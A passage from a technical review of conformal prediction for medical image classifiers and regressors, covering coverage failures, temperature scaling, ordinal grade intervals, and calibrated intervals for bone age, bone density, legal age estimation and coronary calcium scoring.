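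Both versions of RAPS exceeded the 90% coverage target on both collections. Neither returned empty sets, and the network's top answer alone was correct more than 90% of the time.

### Why LAC missed its target

LAC's coverage of 80.5% is puzzling because the proof guarantees at least 90% on average. Chance cannot explain the gap, since coverage with 1,000 calibration images would typically fall within a point or two of the target. The paper reports that LAC "fails entirely" but does not explain why.

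In the table, every LAC set on OrganAMNIST had one class or none, and about 98% of the sets with one class were right (80.5 out of 82.0), so the coverage was lost through the empty sets. A network that is more accurate than its coverage target normally produces some empty sets, but about 8% would have been enough to bring coverage down to 90%. The threshold for including a class was too high for the test images, which suggests that the network was more confident on the calibration images.

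The way the benchmark divides its images makes this likely. Octadion and colleagues calibrated on part of the official validation images. According to *MedMNIST v2*, the 6,491 OrganAMNIST validation images come from only 16 CT scans in the original training collection, while the test images come from 70 scans in a separate test collection. Images from one scan resemble one another, much as gradings from one spine do. For PathMNIST, *Failure Detection in Deep Neural Networks for Medical Imaging* reports that the training and validation images were split at random from the same 100,000 image patches, which come from 86 tissue slides. The test patches come from 25 slides from another study, so only validation patches can come from slides the network saw in training.

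The researchers also stopped training when accuracy on the validation images no longer improved. This breaks the guarantee, as does choosing between two networks on the calibration images, though the effect is probably smaller.

This explanation is an inference, and a programming error could also have caused the low coverage. Pooling and shuffling the validation and test images, then calibrating on a random share, would help to distinguish the two. If LAC then reached 90% coverage, the split would be the cause. The paper reports no such check. The RAPS figures cannot replace it, because RAPS sets are never empty and would have exceeded 90% coverage even with a bad threshold.

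### A benchmark of scores beyond these three

Boman (2026), in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, compared a wider range of scores on three collections of everyday photographs with 10, 100 and 1,000 classes, using four networks. Because a single coverage target can favour one score by accident, Boman averaged the set size over all error rates from 0.1% up to the network's own error rate. These averages include very strict targets, so they are larger than the set sizes at 90% coverage.

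One score measures how far the network's output for an image lies from the average output for calibration images of the candidate class. It gave the smallest sets for every network and image collection except the two ResNet-family networks on ImageNet. For those two, the smallest sets came from a score that estimates how far the network's internal representation of the image would have to move to produce the candidate label. With a 50-layer ResNet and 100 classes, sets averaged 2.8 classes with the distance to the class average, 4.9 with RAPS and 6.7 with APS.

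How a score measures distance can affect set size more than the idea behind the score. One simple score compares the softmax output with a perfect answer, which is 1 for the candidate label and 0 for all others. In Boman's tests on ImageNet with the same 50-layer network, the average set had 138 classes when this score used straight-line distance and 8.5 when it used the angle between the two vectors.

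Boman also found that randomisation is unnecessary, since calibration guarantees coverage for any fixed u. Replacing the random u with 0.001 shrank the average APS set for 100 classes from 18.2 to 6.7. Setting u to exactly zero causes a problem, however, because every image whose true class ranks first then scores zero. If the network's accuracy exceeds the target coverage, the threshold is also zero, and coverage equals the accuracy whatever the target.

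With ten classes, the number closest to most medical tasks, APS with the small u matched or beat RAPS for all four networks. A list of ten classes has no long tail for RAPS to cut off. Boman used a single lambda throughout and no medical images, so the ranking could change with tuning or on a hospital's own scans. The score based on distance to a class average also needs enough calibration images of each class, and there may be too few for a rare disease.

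### How temperature scaling changes the sets

Temperature scaling makes a classifier's probabilities more honest, so one might expect it to make the sets smaller too. Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, found otherwise. They measured sets at a 90% target before and after scaling:

| Network and data | LAC | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
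| 50-layer network, 100 classes | 1.62 → 1.57 | 5.31 → 9.14 | 2.88 → 4.96 |
| 152-layer network, 1,000 classes | 1.95 → 1.92 | 6.34 → 11.1 | 2.71 → 4.30 |

Coverage stayed at 90% throughout. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports the same pattern on aerial photographs, where the sets stayed almost the same size for LAC and grew for APS and RAPS.

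Overconfident networks need a temperature above 1, which flattens the softmax values. A temperature of 2 lowers the clear skin photograph's top value from 0.94 to 0.65, and its running totals become 0.65, 0.77, 0.84 and 0.90. The ambiguous photograph's values were already flat, so its totals fall less, to 0.27, 0.50, 0.68, 0.82 and 0.92. The APS threshold depends mostly on hard calibration images, so it also falls only modestly, say from 0.95 to 0.86. The ambiguous photograph keeps its four classes, but the clear one now gets three instead of one. The LAC sets do not change, because a softmax cutoff of 0.20 still separates the same classes in both photographs.

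Dabah and Tirer proved that the APS threshold always falls as the temperature rises above 1. Their explanation of why the sets grow is less complete and relies on simplifying assumptions. As the sets grew, coverage became more even across classes. Among the 5% of classes with the worst coverage in the 100-class test, the average gap from the target shrank from 12.6 to 9.0 percentage points for APS, while LAC showed no clear trend across the tests.

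Temperature can affect other scores differently. *Conformal Prediction for Deep Classifier via Label Ranking* (2023) proposes SAPS, a variant of APS that keeps only the largest softmax value and replaces the others with a fixed penalty per rank. SAPS sets were smallest at a temperature of 1.3, which also gave the best-calibrated probabilities.

For developers who want both calibrated probabilities and small APS or RAPS sets, Dabah and Tirer suggest using one temperature for the probability shown to the doctor and another for building the set. Developers can choose the second by measuring set size and class coverage at several temperatures on images outside the conformal calibration set.

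## Intervals over ordered disease grades

LAC, APS and RAPS ignore the order of the classes, so their prediction sets can skip a grade on a severity scale. Suppose a network that grades spinal canal narrowing gives a scan softmax values of 0.40 for no narrowing, 0.12 for mild, 0.13 for moderate and 0.35 for severe (these numbers are invented, as are those in the worked examples below). With a LAC threshold of 0.80, which admits softmax values of at least 0.20, the set contains "none" and "severe" but not "mild" or "moderate".

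### Why a range of grades should have no gaps

Severity grades divide one continuous quantity, here the width of the spinal canal, into bands. If the canal could be either wide open or nearly closed, it could also be partly narrowed, so the middle grades belong in the set too. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Ordinal Classification* (Dey, Merugu and Kaveri, 2023) gives the similar example of a set containing only stage 1 and stage 4 cancer.

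When a prediction set has a gap, its size also understates the uncertainty. *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (Haas, Killmaier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors estimating survival with advanced melanoma. Some expect less than a year, while others, thinking of the results of immunotherapy, expect well over five. A set of just those two categories has size two, the same as a set of two neighbouring categories, although the doctors disagree far more. The unbroken range from one category to the other has size four.

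Filling the gap in a prediction set adds grades that may be unlikely, and the set no longer shows that the prediction was split between the extremes. *Distribution-free Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification* (Chakraborty, Tyagi and colleagues, 2024) gives procedures for sets with and without gaps. *Effect of Data Augmentation on Conformal Prediction for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025) keeps every grade of this diabetic eye disease whose p-value exceeds the error rate, so its sets can have gaps.

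Gaps are common when the network is weak. Haas and colleagues tested a network on small retinal photographs with five grades of diabetic retinopathy, and its most probable grade was right only 52% of the time. At a 90% coverage target, about 20% of LAC sets and 25% of APS sets had a gap. At a 98% target, the shares fell to about 5% and 6% because the sets held four of the five grades on average, leaving little room for a gap.

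The simplest way to turn a prediction set with gaps into an interval is to add the missing grades, so that a set of grades 2, 4 and 6 becomes 2 to 6. Dey and colleagues point out that this makes the sets larger than the coverage target requires, because calibration chose the threshold for the sets before the grades were added.

### Ordinal APS

Lu, Angelopoulos and Pomerantz proposed ordinal adaptive prediction sets, or ordinal APS, which build an unbroken range from the start. Like APS, the method adds up softmax values until they reach a calibrated total, here called lambda, but it adds only neighbouring grades:

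1. Start with the grade that has the highest softmax value.
2. Look at the grades just below and just above the range, and add the one with the higher softmax value.
3. Repeat step 2 until the softmax values in the range total at least lambda.

If the probability of the most probable grade alone reaches lambda, the range is that single grade. Calibration picks the smallest lambda at which the ranges contain the true grade for at least ⌈(n + 1)(1 − alpha)⌉ of the n calibration images. Raising lambda can lengthen a range but never removes a grade from it, so each calibration image has one value of lambda at which its true grade enters. This value is the image's nonconformity score, and the rank argument then gives the usual coverage guarantee.

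The published pseudocode starts the running total at zero instead of at the top grade's softmax value, so it would give every scan at least two grades for any positive lambda. The average interval sizes in the study are well below two, so the code presumably includes that value in the total.

For a scan with softmax values of 0.10 for none, 0.48 for mild, 0.33 for moderate and 0.09 for severe, and a calibrated lambda of 0.80, the range starts at mild, the grade with the highest value. Moderate has a higher value than none, so it enters next and brings the total to 0.81. This exceeds lambda, so the range is "mild to moderate". For the scan whose values peak at both ends, the range starts at none and has to include mild and moderate to reach severe. It then contains all four grades, so the doctor learns only that the network's output does not narrow down the grade.

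### Ordinal CDF

Lu, Angelopoulos and Pomerantz compared their method with one they call ordinal CDF, after the cumulative distribution function. It adds up the softmax values from the lowest grade, which gives 0.10, 0.58, 0.91 and 1.00 for the same scan. Each grade then covers part of the scale from 0 to 1. Mild, for example, runs from 0.10 to 0.58, and severe from 0.91 to 1.00. Ordinal CDF starts at the most likely grade and widens the range by a calibrated lambda in both directions on this scale. It resembles conformalized quantile regression, which widens an interval for a measurement, but it applies to discrete grades.

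Under a literal reading of the paper's one-sentence description, the range is centered on 0.58, the cumulative value of mild. If lambda is 0.35, the range runs from 0.23 to 0.93 and overlaps mild, moderate and severe, one grade more than ordinal APS gave.

A similar method for pixel values takes a lower and an upper quantile from the softmax distribution. *Image-to-Image Regression with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification and Applications in Imaging* (2022) notes that such a range can end only at the edge of a class, which may make it wider than necessary. With four disease grades, the ends of the range can move only in steps of a quarter of the scale.

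### The lumbar spine study

Lu and colleagues tested LAC, ordinal APS and ordinal CDF on MRI scans of the lower back from 409 patients. DeepSPINE, an existing system, had graded the narrowing, or stenosis, at six disc levels, both in the central canal and in the left and right openings where nerves leave the spine. This gave 6,093 gradings on a four-point scale from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). The true grades came from a program that searched the radiologists' reports for keywords, so "coverage" here means agreement with the wording of a report.

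Each of 100 random trials used 5% of the patients for calibration, about 20 people with some 300 gradings, and the rest for testing. With a 90% coverage target, all three methods covered 90% on average. The sets averaged 1.28 grades for LAC and ordinal APS, and 3.44 out of 4 for ordinal CDF. Ordinal CDF also needed much larger sets at the other four targets, which ranged from 80% to 99%.

The coverage of ordinal APS had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across trials, compared with about 1.7 expected from 300 independent gradings. Such extra variation would be expected when each patient contributes many similar gradings.

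LAC and ordinal APS almost always returned the same sets. The network was accurate, and with only four grades its softmax values hardly ever had two peaks, so LAC rarely left a gap between grades in a set. Lu and colleagues expect the two methods' sets to differ more on scales with more grades.

| Disc level, top to bottom | Average severity (0–3) | Ordinal APS: coverage | Mean size | Ordinal CDF: coverage | Mean size |
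|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T12-L1 | 0.04 | 98.6% | 1.04 | 99.7% | 3.97 |
| L1-L2 | 0.18 | 95.4% | 1.12 | 97.5% | 3.84 |
| L2-L3 | 0.48 | 90.1% | 1.26 | 90.4% | 3.50 |
| L3-L4 | 0.75 | 85.7% | 1.42 | 84.3% | 3.17 |
| L4-L5 | 1.06 | 83.2% | 1.48 | 81.7% | 2.86 |
| L5-S1 | 0.71 | 85.7% | 1.41 | 84.4% | 3.20 |

Ordinal APS exceeded its coverage target at the top of the lumbar spine, where nearly every disc level is normal, and fell short lower down, where stenosis is common. The ranges got longer towards L4-L5, but not by enough to meet the target. Coverage was also lower for "mild" and "moderate" cases than for "none" and "severe" cases, even though their sets were larger. About 67% of all gradings were "none", and these easy cases raised the average coverage.

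### Why ordinal CDF became so wide

Lu and colleagues report the width without explaining it. The literal reading of their description suggests a mechanism:

1. Correcting some mistakes takes a large lambda. Suppose that the scan with a cumulative value of 0.58 for mild really shows no stenosis. To include "none", the range has to cross the whole stretch that belongs to mild, so lambda must be at least 0.48. If such overestimates make up a large enough share of the cases, the 90% target forces lambda up.
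2. Every scan gets the same lambda. Take a clearly normal scan with softmax values of 0.95, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01. Its range starts at 0.95, and the three other grades together occupy only the last 0.05 of the scale. A lambda of 0.35 takes in all of them.
3. Most scans are of this kind, since two thirds of the gradings are "none".

For the normal scan, the Ordinal APS interval contains only the most probable grade, because that grade's probability of 0.95 already exceeds the required 0.80.

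The results by disc level fit this explanation. Ordinal CDF gave its widest ranges, 3.97 grades, at T12-L1, where the spines were healthiest. Its narrowest ranges were at L4-L5. A clearly severe scan would get a short range because its cumulative value is already 1.00, so the range can extend only downward, through the long stretch of cumulative values that belongs to severe.

A width of 3.44 is close to useless, since pure noise would reach 90% coverage with an average width of 3.6 grades. Predicting "none to moderate" for every patient, without using the scans, would do better. Because 67% of gradings are 0 and the average severity is 0.54, at most about one grading in ten can be above moderate, so this fixed interval would cover about 90% or more with a width of 3.

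The problem also occurs outside spine imaging. In *Provably Minimum-Length Conformal Prediction Sets for Ordinal Classification*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the same baseline, ordinal CDF, on four non-medical datasets, and it gave the widest ranges on all of them. When estimating age from a photograph of a face, its ranges averaged 74 years, compared with 32 for ordinal APS.

### Reviewing the most uncertain patients

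Lu and colleagues also examined whether large prediction sets could be used to flag scans for closer review. They scored each patient's uncertainty as the average set size over all disc levels and sites, then reviewed the 70 patients with the highest scores. A neuroradiologist with more than 20 years of experience decided what counted as a significant anomaly.

Seventeen of the 70 patients had an anomaly. Metal implants had distorted 11 scans and movement had blurred four. One patient had a large tumour in the spinal canal, and one had achondroplasia, a form of dwarfism that alters the spine. In a random sample of 70 patients, five had an anomaly, in each case a metal implant. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.05).

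The score is therefore a useful but imprecise flag, since 53 of the 70 flagged patients had no such anomaly. The comparison also does not show whether a simpler flag, such as a low top softmax value, would have found the same scans. Lu and colleagues suggest either marking uncertain gradings for extra scrutiny or hiding them from the radiologist, and they call for a prospective study to test this.

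### Breast density

In *Three Applications of Conformal Prediction for Rating Breast Density in Mammography*, Lu, Chang and colleagues (2022) studied another four-step scale, from entirely fatty to extremely dense. Dense tissue can hide a tumour and is associated with a higher risk of cancer. They used data from a trial with 108,230 mammograms from 33 sites and applied LAC, which ignores the order of the categories.

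With a 95% target, 56% of the prediction sets contained all four categories. Removing these sets raised the agreement between network and radiologists from 0.61 to 0.72 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Coverage among the remaining mammograms was only 88%. Coverage dropped because a set with all four categories always contains the truth, so the other 44% of sets need only about 89% coverage for the total to reach 95%. A radiologist who saw only these smaller sets would therefore be relying on coverage below the 95% target.

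### Shorter ranges and smaller misses

Later methods try to shorten the ranges or to limit how far a range falls from the true grade when it misses. Ordinal APS can return a longer range than necessary because at each step it compares only the next grade on either side. Consider softmax values of 0.02, 0.16, 0.36, 0.14 and 0.32 for the five retinopathy grades (none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative) and a lambda of 0.80. The range starts at moderate, adds mild because 0.16 is more than 0.14, and then adds severe and proliferative to reach 0.80, so it contains four grades. The range from moderate to proliferative has only three grades and totals 0.82.

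Zhang and colleagues proposed min-CPS, which finds the shortest range that includes the top grade and reaches lambda. Its ranges were 3% to 40% shorter than those of ordinal APS on their four datasets. The scales in those datasets have dozens of steps, such as ages in years or prices in cents, and a scale with four grades leaves less room to shorten the ranges. On the spine scans, ordinal APS usually returned the same sets as an exact search.

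Exact search can drop a true grade from the range as lambda rises, while the coverage proof requires the grade to stay once it has entered. In the retinopathy example, the shortest range is "mild to moderate" at a lambda of 0.51, but mild drops out at 0.80. Zhang and colleagues prove coverage only for softmax values that fall steadily with distance from the top grade. In their tests, coverage on the calibration data still rose steadily with lambda, and all the ranges came close to their targets.

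Dey and colleagues change the network instead, so that its softmax values always have a single peak. Their method, COPOC, turns the last layer's outputs into a rising sequence r_1 ≤ r_2 ≤ … ≤ r_K and uses −|r_k| as the logit for grade k. The logits rise until the sequence passes zero and fall afterwards, so LAC and APS can return sets without gaps. On the retinal photographs, with a 90% coverage target, the average set size was 3.03 grades with COPOC, 3.28 with ordinal APS and 3.6 with ordinary APS after the gaps in its sets were filled. Unlike ordinal APS and min-CPS, COPOC requires retraining the network.

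Haas and colleagues compared several of these methods on the retinal photographs and on 400 microscope images of breast tissue, graded as normal, benign, in situ carcinoma or invasive carcinoma. They averaged over 50 random splits, with a target of 90%:

| Method | Retina: mean size (of 5) | Breast tissue: mean size (of 4) | Gaps possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAC | 2.78 | 1.45 | yes |
| APS | 2.96 | 1.47 | yes |
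| min-CPS | 2.85 | 1.61 | no |
| COPOC with APS | 3.14 | 2.16 | no |
| Ranked probability score | 3.13 | 1.79 | no |
| Ordinal CDF | 4.41 | 2.59 | no |

Requiring unbroken ranges added little to set size here, since min-CPS returned only 0.07 grades more than LAC on the retinal images and 0.16 more on the breast tissue. The network affected set size much more than the method did. Its accuracy was 52% on the retinal images and 84% on the breast tissue, and even the best method needed nearly three of the five retinopathy grades. COPOC did poorly on the breast tissue, where forcing the predicted probabilities to have a single peak lowered the network's accuracy from 84% to 66%. The breast-tissue classes are also less strictly ordered, because not every cancer passes through a benign stage. Set sizes on the breast tissue varied a good deal, with only about 67 calibration images per split.

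Haas and colleagues' own method uses the ranked probability score, which compares the cumulative softmax values F(k) with a perfect forecast for the candidate grade y:

s(y) = (1/(K − 1)) · Σ (F(k) − 1{y ≤ k})², summed over k = 1, …, K − 1.

The term 1{y ≤ k} is 1 if y is at or below grade k and 0 otherwise. Moving up one grade from y changes the score by (2F(y) − 1)/(K − 1). This change is negative until F(y) reaches one half and positive afterwards. The score therefore falls to the median grade and then rises, so the grades with scores below any threshold form an unbroken range. For the scan with probability 0.48 for mild, the four scores are 0.33, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.39.

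The method is designed to keep misses small. When its intervals missed the true retinopathy grade, they missed by 1.15 grades on average, compared with 1.36 for min-CPS. On the breast tissue data with a 95% coverage target, its misses averaged 1.06 grades, compared with 1.87 for min-CPS. However, its intervals were wider, containing 2.86 grades on average instead of 1.98.

Centring the range on the median can mislead when the softmax values have two peaks. For the scan with 0.40 for none and 0.35 for severe, the ranked probability scores from none to severe are 0.24, 0.17, 0.18 and 0.28. A threshold of 0.20 gives "mild to moderate", two grades to which the network assigns a combined 25%. That range is at most one grade from the truth, but a doctor would take the scan for a mild or moderate case when the network's highest values are for a normal canal and a severely narrowed one.

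## Intervals for measurements and for the probability itself

Some networks estimate a number from an image, such as a child's bone age, the volume of an organ or lesion, or a radiomic feature (a computed value describing a region's shape, brightness or texture). Split conformal prediction works as before, except that the candidate labels are now all possible values. With the usual scores, the values that pass the threshold form a single interval.

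### Three ways to build an interval

In these formulas, ŷ(x) is the network's estimate for image x, y is a candidate value and q is the calibrated threshold. The simplest score is the absolute residual, the distance between the estimate and the candidate value:

s(x, y) = |y − ŷ(x)|

interval: [ŷ(x) − q, ŷ(x) + q]

Every patient's interval has the same width, 2q. If the threshold q is 11 months, the interval is ±11 months for both sharp and blurred X-rays.

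To get wider intervals for harder images, the network can also predict û(x), the standard deviation it expects its error to have on that image. The score divides the residual by it:

s(x, y) = |y − ŷ(x)| / û(x)

interval: [ŷ(x) − q · û(x), ŷ(x) + q · û(x)]

With a threshold of 2, an X-ray with a predicted standard deviation of 4 months gets an interval of ±8 months, and one with a predicted standard deviation of 8 months gets ±16 months. Developers usually train the prediction ŷ and its standard deviation û together with a penalty based on the Gaussian distribution, (y − ŷ)²/û² + log û². A large û shrinks the first term and raises the second, so it lowers the total penalty only where the errors are large.

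Conformalized quantile regression (CQR) does without a central estimate. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, proposed training a network to predict a lower quantile q_lo(x) and an upper quantile q_hi(x). For 90% coverage these are usually the values that 5% and 95% of similar patients would fall below. The training penalty is lopsided. For the 95% quantile, a prediction that is too low costs 19 times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, which pushes the output up until only about one true value in twenty lies above it. The resulting range has no coverage guarantee, so a calibration step follows:

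s(x, y) = max(q_lo(x) − y, y − q_hi(x))

interval: [q_lo(x) − q, q_hi(x) + q]

The score is the distance by which the true value falls outside the predicted range, and it is negative when the value falls inside. If a network's ranges are too wide, the threshold is negative and calibration narrows them.

### A quantile network that reads six months too high

CQR adds the same amount at both ends of the interval, which is wasteful if the network's errors lean one way. Suppose a hospital calibrates bone-age networks on 19 children with a 90% target. One network gives a single estimate, and the true ages differ from it by these numbers of months (invented for illustration):

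−12, −10, −8, −7, −5, −4, −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11

With 19 children, the threshold is the 18th smallest score. The 18th smallest absolute residual is 11 months, so the simple method returns the estimate ±11 months. A second network predicts quantiles, and for every child its range happens to be the first network's estimate ±10 months. The 18th smallest CQR score is then 1 month, which widens the range to the same ±11 months.

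If the quantile network predicts six months too high, its range runs from −4 to +16. The child at −12 is then 8 months below the range, and the child at −10 is 6 months below. The threshold is 6, so CQR extends the range by 6 months at both ends, even though no child lies above it.

| Method | Interval relative to the estimate | Width in months |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute residuals | −11 to +11 | 22 |
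| CQR, unbiased range | −11 to +11 | 22 |
| CQR, range six months too high | −10 to +22 | 32 |
| Same biased range, each end adjusted separately | −12 to +11 | 23 |

The last row uses asymmetric adjustment, which Romano and colleagues also describe. It calibrates the lower and upper ends separately, each with an error rate of 5%. The lower end moves down by 8 months and the upper end by 5. *Regression Conformal Prediction under Bias* (Cheung, Netherton and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for both absolute residuals and CQR, a constant bias b can widen a symmetric interval by up to 2|b|, here 12 months, but does not change the width of an asymmetric one.

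Asymmetric adjustment widens intervals when there is no bias, because each end has to meet its own error rate. In the example, it adds one month. On the benchmark data sets of Romano and colleagues, it raised the average width of CQR intervals from 1.40 to 1.58. It also needs more calibration data, since an error rate of 5% at each end requires at least 19 cases, compared with 9 for a symmetric 90% interval.

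Cheung and colleagues saw both effects in CT scans reconstructed from a reduced number of X-ray views. For each of 20 patients, they calibrated on the other 19 and tested on that patient, with an 85% coverage target. The reconstructions overestimated the volume of the right lung by about 66 cm³, and asymmetric intervals for it were 109 cm³ shorter on average than symmetric ones. For the heart, where the bias was about 20 cm³, the asymmetric intervals were 365 cm³ longer. With so few patients, the most extreme case determines each end of an asymmetric interval.

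A quantile network can also give ranges that are too wide, which Romano and colleagues report happens occasionally. Calibration fully corrects this if the ranges are too wide by the same amount for everyone. If the network gave ±20 months to all 19 children, the threshold would be −9 and the intervals would again be ±11. But if it gave ±25 months to the clear X-rays and ±10 to the others, and the largest errors occurred among the others, those errors would give a threshold of 1. The clear X-rays would then get ±26 months, more than twice the width of the simple method's intervals. Romano and colleagues suggest choosing the quantile levels by cross-validation on the training data, which can shorten the intervals without affecting the guarantee.

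### Which method gives the narrowest intervals

Romano and colleagues compared the three constructions on 11 data sets without images, on subjects such as medical spending, bike rentals and the strength of concrete. With small neural networks and a 90% target, the average width, in units of each data set's average absolute value, was 2.16 for absolute residuals, 1.81 for scaled residuals and 1.40 for CQR. All three covered 90%, while the quantile network without calibration covered 88.5%.

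The ranking was different on medical images. Nizhar, Frenkel and Goldberger (2026), in *Clinical Measurements with Calibrated Instance-Dependent Confidence Interval*, compared CQR with two methods that predict a Gaussian variance for each image. One multiplies the variance by a factor fitted on validation images. The other, the scaled-residual method above, sets the factor by conformal calibration. Across several medical imaging data sets and network architectures, they found the scaled-residual method the most effective way to get small intervals with a coverage guarantee.

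The two results may differ because of how the scaled method learned its spread. Romano and colleagues trained a second model on the errors that the first model made on its own training data. They point out that a large network can fit its training data almost perfectly, so these errors give little information about where it will fail on new cases. Training the mean and variance together may suffer less from this problem. Every training image also contributes to a variance estimate, whereas the 5% and 95% quantiles depend mostly on the few cases near the extremes. Measurement errors on images may also be more symmetric than errors in predicting medical bills, and two separate quantiles help most when errors are lopsided. These explanations are conjectures, so a developer with a new measurement would do well to try both methods.

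CQR can also improve if the quantile model gets better information. In *ConRad*, Cheung, Veeraraghavan and Balakrishnan (2026) studied radiomic features that software computes after a network has outlined a lesion or organ. Their method predicts the quantiles of a feature's true value from its computed value, the size and shape of the outline, the brightness inside it, and the network's uncertainty along its border. They tested 171 features from five image collections: skin photographs, bowel endoscopy, chest X-rays, and two sets of thyroid ultrasound. In each of 50 random splits, they used 40% of the images to train the quantile model, 40% for calibration and 20% for testing.

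In every split, ConRad was compared with whichever of three other methods gave the narrowest intervals. These were absolute residuals, CQR using only the computed feature value, and CQR using everything except the border uncertainty. ConRad's intervals were about 5% to 6% narrower on the skin photographs, the chest X-rays and one thyroid set, 2% narrower on the other thyroid set, and no narrower on the endoscopy images. Average coverage was at least 90% for 170 of the 171 features, and 89.9% for the other. In tests that removed one group of inputs at a time, removing the border uncertainty widened the intervals most, by about 5% on average.

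The study gives no clinical thresholds for these features to compare the interval widths with. If an interval for a lesion's diameter were 10 mm wide, a 5% reduction would shorten it to 9.5 mm. That would change a decision only for the few patients whose interval just crosses a treatment threshold.

### Bone age and bone density

In *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models Under Label Noise*, Cohen, Goldberger and Tirer (2025) used the scaled-residual method to build intervals for bone age. They trained a network on a public collection of children's hand X-rays, using 60% of the images for training, 10% for calibration and 30% for testing. With a 90% target, the intervals contained the bone age in 90.1% of test cases and had an average width of 0.66 standard deviations of the bone ages in the collection. Faghani, Horst and Erickson (2024), in *A Technical Exploration of Bone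 Age Prediction with Machine Learning Regression Algorithms*, give that standard deviation as 41.7 months, so the average interval is about 27 months wide, or roughly ±14 months.

Doctors commonly regard a bone age as delayed or advanced when it differs from the child's actual age by more than two standard deviations for healthy children, which is about two years at school age. With an interval of ±14 months, the whole interval lies beyond that limit only when the estimate differs from the child's age by more than about 38 months, and within it only when the difference is less than about 10 months. For differences between 10 and 38 months, the interval includes both normal and abnormal values, so the estimate is still informative but the interval alone does not settle whether the bone age is abnormal.

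The threshold in this experiment was 2.40, whereas 1.64 would have been enough for 90% coverage if the network's errors had followed its predicted Gaussian distribution. The network's own ranges were therefore about a third too narrow, and calibration corrected this.

Errors in the calibration labels make the intervals wider still, because the method does not separate label errors from the network's errors. Cohen and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of about 8 months to the calibration ages, to imitate disagreement between readers. The average width rose to 0.94 standard deviations, or about 39 months, and coverage of the correct ages rose to 94%. Their correction estimates what coverage of the error-free ages would be and lowers the threshold until that estimate reaches 90%. It reduced the width to 0.74, or about 31 months, with 90.1% coverage. However, it requires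 the size and shape of the label errors to be known or estimated, and the researchers tested it only with the Gaussian errors they had added themselves.

Faghani and colleagues applied CQR to the same kind of X-ray, with 700 images for calibration and 725 for testing. The intervals had 97% coverage against a target of 90%. With this many images, chance would typically account for only a point or two of the difference, so the intervals were probably wider than necessary. One possible cause is a calibration step that could widen the network's range but not narrow it. How much wider they were than necessary is unclear because the study reports an average interval of 3.7 without a unit. The unit can hardly be months, since the network's average error was 5.6, presumably in months. If 97% of errors were smaller than 3.7 months, the remaining 3% would have to average more than five years.

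The intervals for bone density are wide enough to span every diagnosis. *Deep Learning-Based BMD Estimation from Radiographs with Conformal Uncertainty Quantification* (Hui and Yeung, 2025) estimates bone density at the femoral neck, in the hip, from knee X-rays. Its intervals are based on absolute residuals, and those of the best-correlated model had a half-width of 0.226 at the 90% level, 0.279 at 95% and 0.389 at 99%. Doctors judge density by the T-score, the number of standard deviations between a patient's density and the average for healthy young adults. A T-score of −2.5 or lower means osteoporosis, and one between −2.5 and −1 means low bone mass.

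One T-score unit at the femoral neck is roughly 0.12 g/cm². If the study's figures are in g/cm², as is usual, the 90% interval extends almost 1.9 T-score units in each direction. A patient with an estimated T-score of −1.75, in the middle of the low-bone-mass range, would get an interval from about −3.6 to +0.1, which includes osteoporosis, low bone mass and normal density. The interval is this wide partly because the knee gives only indirect evidence about the hip. The correlation between estimated and measured density was 0.68.

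Hui and Yeung's formula gives every patient an interval of the same width, although they write that the intervals are wider for difficult patients. They suggest sending patients with wide intervals for a proper density scan, but selecting patients by width would require scaled residuals or CQR.

### Intervals and cut-offs

A wide interval can still be useful when only one end matters. In *A practical artificial intelligence framework for legal age estimation using clavicle computed tomography scans*, Venema, De Luca and colleagues (2026) estimated age from CT scans of the collarbone, the last bone to finish hardening. Courts and asylum authorities use such estimates to decide whether a person without documents is an adult. The network's average error was 1.55 years on 232 test scans of deceased people aged 14 to 25. They calibrated a constant margin and classified a person as an adult only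 if the lower end of the interval was above 18.

| Coverage target | Margin in years | Adults classified as adults | Minors classified as minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interval | 0 | 96% | 26% |
| 80% | 2.09 | 72% | 92% |
| 90% | 2.97 | 62% | 97% |
| 95% | 3.72 | 52% | 100% |
| 99% | 5.60 | 15% | 100% |

Without an interval, the network classified about three quarters of the 38 minors as adults. At the 90% level it misclassified one minor but treated 38% of the adults as minors. At 99%, a person needs an estimated age of 23.6 to count as an adult, and few adults in this age range reach that. Overall accuracy was 29%, compared with 85% without an interval. Which level is best depends on how much worse it is to treat a child as an adult than the reverse.

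These intervals allow for errors at both ends, but the decision uses only the lower end. If overestimates and underestimates were equally common, about 10% of people would be younger than the lower end of an 80% interval. A margin of about 2.1 years, instead of 3.0, would then be enough for a 90% guarantee on the minimum age. But the network tends to overestimate the ages of younger people, which is the dangerous error here, so the guarantee would not hold for minors as a group.

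The margins are probably also a little too small, because Venema and colleagues computed them from the same 184 scans they had used to choose the network's design and decide when to stop training. The average error was 1.34 years on those scans and 1.55 years on the test scans.

When patients are grouped into several risk categories, an interval determines a patient's category only if it fits inside one of them. In *Conformal Coronary Calcification Volume Estimation with Conditional Coverage via Histogram Clustering*, Jaubert, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) measured the volume of calcium in the heart's arteries on CT scans and converted it to the Agatston score, a standard measure of calcium, with risk limits at 3, 100, 400 and 1,000. A network gave each point in the scan a probability of being calcium. Counting only points above 70% gave a low estimate of the volume, and counting all points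 above 30% gave a high one. They then calibrated this range with the CQR score, which works for any lower and upper estimate.

They checked whether the intervals separated reliable risk categories from unreliable ones. Ideally, an interval stays inside one category when the predicted category is right and crosses a category limit when it is wrong. At coverage targets of 90% or more, so many intervals crossed a limit that this distinction disappeared. The team therefore chose 85%, the highest target at which the intervals still helped. Researchers usually choose the error rate before checking how useful the intervals are.

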